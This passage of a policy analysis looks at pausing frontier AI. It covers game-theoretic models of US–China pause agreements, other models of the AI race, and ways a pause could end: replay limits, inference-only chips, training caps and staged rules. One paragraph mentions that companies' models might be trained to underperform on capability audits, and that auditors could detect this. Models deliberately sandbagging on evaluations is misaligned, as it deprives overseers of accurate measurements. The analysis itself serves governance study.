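The deadline depends heavily on its inputs. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the proposed pause at 36 months.

| Change | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
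| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower's own research runs at 27 percent of the leader's pace | 8.0 |
| Follower has the leader's compute | Never |

If monitoring costs less, the same budget produces more findings, so a response time of 3.4 months is enough. By month 31.8, a secret program could no longer pass the leader before the pause's scheduled end, because less time remains than it would need to catch up.

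Under matched safety research, the agreement commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this along with the pause. In the takeoff model, this cuts the risk of a 36-month mutual pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the assumed 10 percent risk, which raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a response time of 5.4 months suffices. The follower's catch-up time doesn't change. A halt to chip production would lengthen it, because the follower catches up only while compute grows.

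The 27 percent row is the closest match to the compute gap ChinaTalk reports. In that row, the agreement lasts eight months instead of almost nineteen. That row still assumes a six-month lag, and a longer lag would add some time.

The value of control matters at least as much, and Gan says no evidence guides his choice of number. If control were worth 2 instead of 4, cheating and cooperating would have the same payoff, 1.6, and the agreement would need no monitoring. If it were worth 8, cooperation would end around month 11. (Both results are new calculations from his formulas.) Gan also gives both countries the same stakes. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that calling it a race oversimplifies their different goals. If China cares more about cheap, widely used AI than about control over the most advanced systems, it has less reason to cheat than Gan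 assumes.

The risks in the game are also milder than those in the takeoff model, where a race carries an 80 percent probability of catastrophe. At that level of risk, restarting after catching a cheater would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the leader would do better to keep waiting. Its threat to restart would not be credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of a race, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the scenario with a 25 percent risk at full speed, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately at the usual monitoring cost.

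Overtaking a paused leader probably would not be decisive either. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during the pause but loses the benefit of diffusion once it is ahead. The leader restarts on schedule and still completes its takeoff first, in month 39.6. The deadline therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for a military or cyber attack.

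As long as compute grows and the follower does some research of its own, the time to respond falls toward zero, though how soon is less certain. An agreement could allow for the shrinking response time by requiring faster detection each year.

### Other models of the race

Several other papers are about whether rivals would restrain themselves at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which is disastrous for both. Whether the states race depends on how bad each thinks losing control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely.

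Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The paper's formulas imply that a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It would pause even against a racing rival only if the ratio were at least about 8.9. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. With twice as much uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances less.

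The result refutes the claim that a pause must be against a state's interests. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a preprint from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, acknowledges that this doesn't show states will pause. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Each state chooses only once in the model, so it can't show how an agreement might weaken over time.

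*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a gloomier conclusion from a similar starting point. In its model, each country expects the same harm from a catastrophe whether or not it moves first, so that harm cancels out of the decision and fear of coming second drives the race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the harm doesn't cancel out, because a country that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely. The two papers therefore disagree about whether a country reduces its own danger by pausing. Pausing probably reduces it when that country is the likely winner, but much less when its rival would build the same system soon afterwards.

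*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, which is between 0 and a firm's top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the hazard of an all-out race compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are equilibria. Above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never does.

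Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which favors restraint. Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range. If a firm can hide its progress for six months, it gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work (at g = 0.5) before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and China. But unused compute doesn't accumulate in their model, so a mutual slowdown doesn't become more fragile the longer it lasts, whereas in Gan's model it does.

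Restraint gets harder with more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. They do so because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so each may as well try to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). The paper also finds that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too.

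*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs. When one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow only part of the way to that pace. A rule that binds every lab would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69.

The follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* responds to the leader's pace only through diffusion. If a real rival also slowed down when the leader paused, the leader could wait longer than 12 months and the global risk would be lower than Gan calculates. If the rival instead saw the pause as its chance to win and moved more compute into research, the leader would have less time.

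## Can a pause end without a sudden jump?

If a pause expires without restrictions, a lab can immediately use all the compute it has accumulated. In Gan's scenario, with safety research at its usual share, the probability of catastrophe after a one-year pause is 52 percent if labs can catch up freely, compared with 40 percent if development resumes at its old pace. A government can avoid this added risk by deciding in advance how the pause will end, though some endings are much easier to enforce than others.

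### Resuming at the old pace

One option is to limit the share of compute that a lab may use for capability research after the pause. At full speed the lab gives research a share x₀ of its compute, which in month u of the takeoff period amounts to x₀K(u). A lab that starts τ months late has e^(Gτ) times as much compute when it reaches the same stage. If it cuts its research share by that factor, research gets

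x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀K(u),

exactly what it would have had without the pause. In Gan's model, equal research compute at equal capability means equal speed, so the lab reaches every milestone τ months late and never catches up. This is the replay.

After a one-year pause, the lab's compute has quadrupled, so the lab can do the research that once took half of its compute with one eighth. It can give the 37.5 percent this frees to safety research or to customers.

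The limit has to last for the whole takeoff period, because at every stage the lab has four times the compute it would have had without the pause. If the government dropped the limit halfway through, research could immediately double in speed, and the models would by then be more dangerous than when the pause ended. The replay avoids this problem only because, by assumption, the danger in the main version of the model ends with the takeoff period.

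The calculation also leaves out algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient during the pause, effective compute would grow twelvefold, and the lab would have to cut its research share to about 4 percent to keep to the old pace. A regulator would have to estimate the efficiency gain, and if its estimate were too low, development would go faster than planned.

Longer pauses need much tighter limits. The table applies the same equations to pauses at the start of takeoff.

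| Length of pause | Growth in compute | Research share for a replay | Research speed at restart with the usual 50 percent | Remaining takeoff with the usual 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2-fold | 25 percent | 1.4 times | 14.4 months |
| 1 year | 4-fold | 12.5 percent | 2 times | 11.2 months |
| 2 years | 16-fold | 3.1 percent | 4 times | 6.5 months |
| 5 years | 1,024-fold | 0.05 percent | 32 times | 1.0 month |

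The last row makes the unlikely assumption that compute keeps doubling every six months through five years without a new model, but it still shows why a replay suits a pause of a year or two much better than a long one. After a one-year pause, a lab that wanted to double its research speed would have to go from using 12.5 percent of its compute to using 50 percent, and inspectors would almost certainly notice. After five years, it would only have to go from 0.05 to 0.2 percent, which it could easily hide among its other work.

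### What a replay can promise

Suppose a government promises, as in Gan's earlier example, that the industry's hazard will stay below 0.0492 a month (about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in any one month) and that no milestone will come more than a year late. The government has to choose its policy before it knows how productive safety research is.

As found earlier, no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value. This minimum is optimistic because it assumes the lab puts all its compute into safety research for the full 30 months allowed, leaving none to develop the model, and it counts only state hazard.

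To find a productivity at which some policy does work, he considers a lab that spends all its compute on safety research for a year, then replays the takeoff with one eighth of its compute on capability research and seven eighths on safety. The hazard is hardest to control at the end of the takeoff, when step hazard is as large as state hazard. Without any safety knowledge, the total would then be 2 × 2.82 = 5.64 a month, about 115 times the ceiling, so the lab needs ln 115 ≈ 4.74 units of knowledge to bring it down to the ceiling.

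At the fitted productivity, the year of pure safety research produces 12 × 2.74 × 0.0861 ≈ 2.83 units. During the 18-month replay, a safety share of 87.5 percent makes learning 2.59 times as fast as usual, which adds 18 × 2.59 × 0.0861 ≈ 4.01 units. The total of 6.84 exceeds the required 4.74, so the policy meets both commitments as long as research productivity is at least 4.74/6.84 ≈ 0.69 times the fitted value.

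Nobody has found a policy that works between 0.57 and 0.69, or shown that none exists. Most of the gap is there because the lower figure leaves out step hazard. The replay needs an eighth of the compute for capability research, but taking this from safety barely slows learning, so it raises the upper figure by only about 3 percent.

At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months, the probability would be 77 percent, slightly worse than at full speed without any rule. The policy does much better because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the last milestone.

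The result holds only if knowledge from the first year still protects the final models. If half of that knowledge fades over the takeoff period, the policy needs research productivity to be 1.07 times the fitted value, so it fails even if the fitted value is right. The fitted value is also a guess, so no regulator can yet tell whether research productivity is above or below any of these thresholds.

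### The price for customers

Under the policy just described, customers get no services for 30 months. Gan measures this loss with a formula in which the monthly value of services is the square root of the compute that serves customers times the quality of the models. Quality rises tenfold over the takeoff period. Customers lose all of the value over two years but only 13 percent over five years, because compute and quality grow so fast that most of the five-year value comes near the end.

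Other versions of the replay cost less.

| First phase, with all compute in safety | Safety share during the replay | Productivity needed, relative to the fitted value | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Probability of catastrophe at the fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 87.5 percent | 0.69 | 100 percent | 13 percent | 2 percent |
| 12 months | 5 percent | 1.08 | 51 percent | 4.7 percent | 9 percent |
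| 7.5 months | 40 percent | 1.00 | 52 percent | 4.1 percent | 8 percent |

The last row shows the replay that gives up the least service while keeping both promises at the fitted productivity. Its first phase is shorter, so compute grows less and the replay needs 21 percent of that compute for capability research. Customers get 39 percent. A government that could rule out a productivity below the fitted value would give up 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent, so it has a practical reason to fund measurements of what safety research achieves.

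These losses are probably underestimates. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever happens, but a lab with no customers for two and a half years would have no revenue to pay for chips. Slower growth in compute would shrink the overhang and leave less spare compute for the replay. The five-year figure also depends on a short takeoff. If takeoff takes 36 months at full speed, customers go without services for 48 of the 60 months and lose 43 percent.

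A government could also slow development from the start instead of pausing. Gan tests a rule that gives capability research 8.3 percent of compute, safety 50 percent and customers the rest throughout the takeoff period. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the rule always lowers the probability of catastrophe, delays no milestone by more than 11.5 months and reduces five-year services by at most 5.2 percent. There is no restart to manage, but the hazard peaks at 0.42 a month, more than eight times the ceiling in the replay.

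### Keeping training chips from accumulating

A replay leaves the extra chips in place and relies on inspectors to control their use. Another approach is to stop making chips that can train frontier models. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed doing this in a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, describe it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (Nautilus). Factories would switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs.

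Some of these chips would have one approved model's architecture and weights built into their circuits. Such chips already exist, as three of the researchers explain in an article for the newspaper Mint, but they are a poor investment while a new model replaces the old one every few months. A long pause would remove that drawback. Once factories made enough inference-only chips, governments would phase out the older training-capable ones, so companies would end the pause with less training hardware than they had at the start. They would have to wait for new chips before training much larger models, so development would restart more gradually.

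Halting or redirecting AI chip production is feasible because so few companies are involved. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. According to the survey, a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today.

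The transition would be slow, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older chips. Until then, companies would need their training-capable chips to serve customers, so the design would do little for a one-year pause beyond the halt in production.

It also leaves the part of the overhang that comes from better algorithms. If researchers with few chips for experiments improved training efficiency only 1.5-fold a year, training would be 58 times as efficient after ten years. Governments would then have to retire more than 98 percent of today's training chips to keep effective training compute from growing. The paper acknowledges that the pause can last only as long as gains in training efficiency allow. The pause would also require a thorough census of existing chips, because a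 hidden stock becomes more valuable as everyone else's shrinks.

Safety research would suffer too, since many experiments require training. The paper suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Inspectors would again have to distinguish safety research from capability research, but only at these few sites rather than in every data center.

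The AI Futures Project would let chips accumulate and destroy them if necessary. It uses the term "dry tinder" for compute that an international agreement keeps out of capability research. Plan A, the US–China agreement in its *AI 2040*, deals with this compute through "mutually assured compute destruction". If the agreement broke down, each country could destroy the chips its rival had added since signing, for example with kill switches, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan.

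If the world's stock of chips had tripled every year for five years, the older chips that survived would make up less than half a percent of the total. The prospect of such a loss would deter cheating, but a false alarm or a stolen code could also destroy most of the compute that customers depend on. Better algorithms would also survive, and Plan A would spread them by requiring frontier training centers to publish their architectures and training methods. After a breakdown, both sides would have few chips but much better algorithms.

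### Capping training runs

A government could instead cap the compute used in any one training run. Such a cap loosens by itself as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a run at the cap after five years achieves what would have taken 3⁵ = 243 times as much compute at the start. At the two growth rates given earlier, the factor is 32 if efficiency doubles each year and 525 if it grows 3.5-fold. A fixed cap therefore slows development rather than pausing it. Unused chips still accumulate, and labs could use them all at once if the government lifted the cap in a single step.

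Some proposals would also slow algorithmic progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a similar regime, in which all large clusters of AI chips move into monitored data centers and governments restrict research on general capabilities or on training spread across many sites. If such restrictions limited algorithmic progress to 1.2-fold a year, the cap would loosen only 2.5-fold in five years. But restricting research means policing ideas and small experiments, which is much harder than finding a large data center.

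The cap could also be lowered over time. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on enforcing a pause, argues that the cap should be adjustable, including downward, because existing models already help researchers build their successors. At threefold annual progress, holding capability constant for five years would mean cutting the cap to 1/243 of its original level. Ignoring improvements in the chips themselves, a run that once needed 100,000 chips would then need about 410 for the same length of time, and many more organizations have 410 chips than 100,000.

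Enforcement would get harder as the cap fell, but perhaps not impossible. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that acquiring chips outside an agreement becomes easier when a violation needs fewer of them, but it finds no cluster size at which the enforcement approach stops working entirely. Training spread over distant sites would also make enforcement harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, but such runs would matter more as the cap fell.

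A threshold can also be based on what AI does instead of how much compute it took. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose specifying when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once companies pass that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research toward safer automation or wider use of existing AI. Better algorithms don't make this kind of threshold less strict, but the government needs reliable tests to know when a company has crossed it.

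A government could end a training cap without a jump by raising it on a schedule. Compute in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, or 14 percent a month. If algorithms had not improved during the pause, a cap that started at the old level and rose by 14 percent a month would restore the earlier pace of progress. If algorithms had become three times as efficient, the cap would have to start at a third of the old level. Progress would then resume from where it stopped, making the delay permanent, but anyone who broke the rule could still use the surplus chips.

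### Lifting limits in stages

The AI Futures Project treats a full pause as a stopgap until the government can manage a more flexible rule. It suggests moving next to one of two rules. The first, compute floors, would require companies to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. The second would let companies use AI models for AI research only if the models had finished training at least nine months earlier. Later, if outside assessors proved competent enough, a cap on each company's risk could replace the rule chosen.

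The example floors leave 5 percent of compute for capability research, and the group assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. The total of 10 percent is close to the 12.5 percent that a replay requires after a one-year pause. In Gan's equations, a lab under these floors would restart at about 89 percent of its old pace (a new calculation). After a two-year pause, it could restart at 1.8 times its old pace, so the government would have to tighten the floors first.

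Auditors would measure the capability of companies' internal models, perhaps with an index such as Epoch AI's, and the government would adjust the floors if progress was too fast or too slow. A company might train its models to underperform on these tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the company's research.

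Under a risk cap, the limit on development speed would loosen by itself, but only as safety research makes progress, because greater safety knowledge permits faster development at the same hazard. Nobody knows in advance how long this will take. In Gan's scenario, a lab that slows down to stay below the cap finishes a year late at the fitted productivity of safety research, 25 months late at half that productivity, and 52 months late at a quarter. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is still 75 percent in the two slower cases, the cap raises it by 7 percentage points at half the productivity and by 20 at a quarter, because the lab spends so long with dangerous models.

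*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) derives a staged rule from more general assumptions. A firm decides how far to scale a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful, and it can't reverse any scaling it has done. People learn about the dangers both by scaling up and by waiting. The regulator caps the scale in each period and raises the cap or leaves it unchanged as information arrives.

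Suppose a new model gives society 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods if it is safe, and does 2 units of harm in each if it is dangerous. The chance that it is safe is 70 percent, and waiting one period reveals whether it is. Releasing it at once is worth 2 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2) = 0.2 on average, while waiting and releasing it only if it is safe is worth 0.7. A firm that gets all of the benefit but bears only half of the harm would expect 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8 from an immediate release. That is more than the 0.7 it would expect from waiting, so it wouldn't wait. The best speed limit delays the release by one period and then rises if the model proves safe.

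The regulator doesn't need to know what the firm knows. If the firm has learned that the model is dangerous, it will choose to stay below the limit, which is also what society wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well under the best adaptive limit as it would if the regulator controlled development directly, using only its own information. No other policy has a better worst case over what the firm might privately learn and how far its interests might differ from society's.

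They also show that, among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This matters for ending a pause, because a government can announce a careful schedule and then change its mind. The results still hold if safety research gradually makes a dangerous technology safe, as long as making it safe is no easier at larger scale.

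The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the level of the technology and block anything above the limit. Stored compute then can't cause a jump, because the limit applies to capability itself. Compute floors and training caps apply to inputs, so they only approximate such a limit, and the approximation is poor when algorithms improve in secret. The model also leaves out rivals, so the only loss from waiting a year is the delayed benefits.

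Plan A combines several of these methods over a much longer period. AI research would continue more slowly, with a ban on rapid automated improvement, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of 2030. By the planned restart in 2040, several companies in several countries would have comparable models and would know how the others trained theirs, so none could count on winning by suddenly speeding up. The compute floors need far less cooperation, but they would have to work within the year or so that competition from a rival allows.

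### Would a government end the pause?

In the 2023 debate about an AI pause on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics objected that societies may be unwilling to end a pause if everyone can foresee a dangerous jump when it ends. Bostrom's worry about a permanent ban rests on officials who always prefer to wait a little longer. With an overhang, a government would have much more reason to fear ending a long pause than a short one, because the danger grows with the pause's length. In the table of pauses above, a lab that resumed freely after one year would complete the takeoff in 11 months, but after five years it would need only one month.

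The objection is strongest against a pause that must end all at once. A government that feared a sudden restart might still accept a replay or a rising limit, and a halt to training-capable chips would keep the physical overhang from growing while the government decided. The government could also tie the end of the pause to results. According to UA.News, Anthropic did this with its 2026 delay in pretraining, saying it would extend the delay if security progress by January was unsatisfactory. Such a condition avoids setting a restart date that arrives before anyone is ready, but it can prolong a pause indefinitely if no one defines how much progress is enough.

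Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, worried about the powers governments would need to enforce one. Gradual endings make this worry more serious because they require longer inspections. In the 18-month scenario, a one-year pause followed by a replay requires 30 months of supervision, and at the end of the replay a lab still has the surplus compute that made supervision necessary.

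One reply is that governments can choose rules that are hard to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute floor applies equally to every company, while a government could use a risk assessment, which depends on judgment, to punish a company it dislikes. Fist and colleagues would avoid any new regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, and they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. For now they recommend preparation, such as developing better ways to verify agreements.

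Supporters also argue that a pause would require narrower powers than critics fear. Under the plan in *The Closing Window*, people could keep using existing AI, and monitoring would concentrate on data centers. That holds only while existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. If companies had already built dangerous ones, governments would have to monitor how people used them and control even small computing clusters. An early pause would therefore need less surveillance than a late one.

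*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay on the same forum, responds to doubts about feasibility by arguing that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Its author is still fairly pessimistic, especially about restraint between countries. A surge of political will might start a pause more easily than it ends one, since a government can't tell from public alarm when the danger has passed.

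Inference-only chips would shift part of the enforcement from inspectors to chip manufacturing, but they would concentrate power in a different way. Someone would have to decide which models the chips may run, and the developers of those models could keep their position for a decade. The Mint article on the hardwired pause warns that these developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulation stopped them from exploiting their market power. Such companies would profit from every extra year of the pause, which would give them a reason to lobby against ending it.
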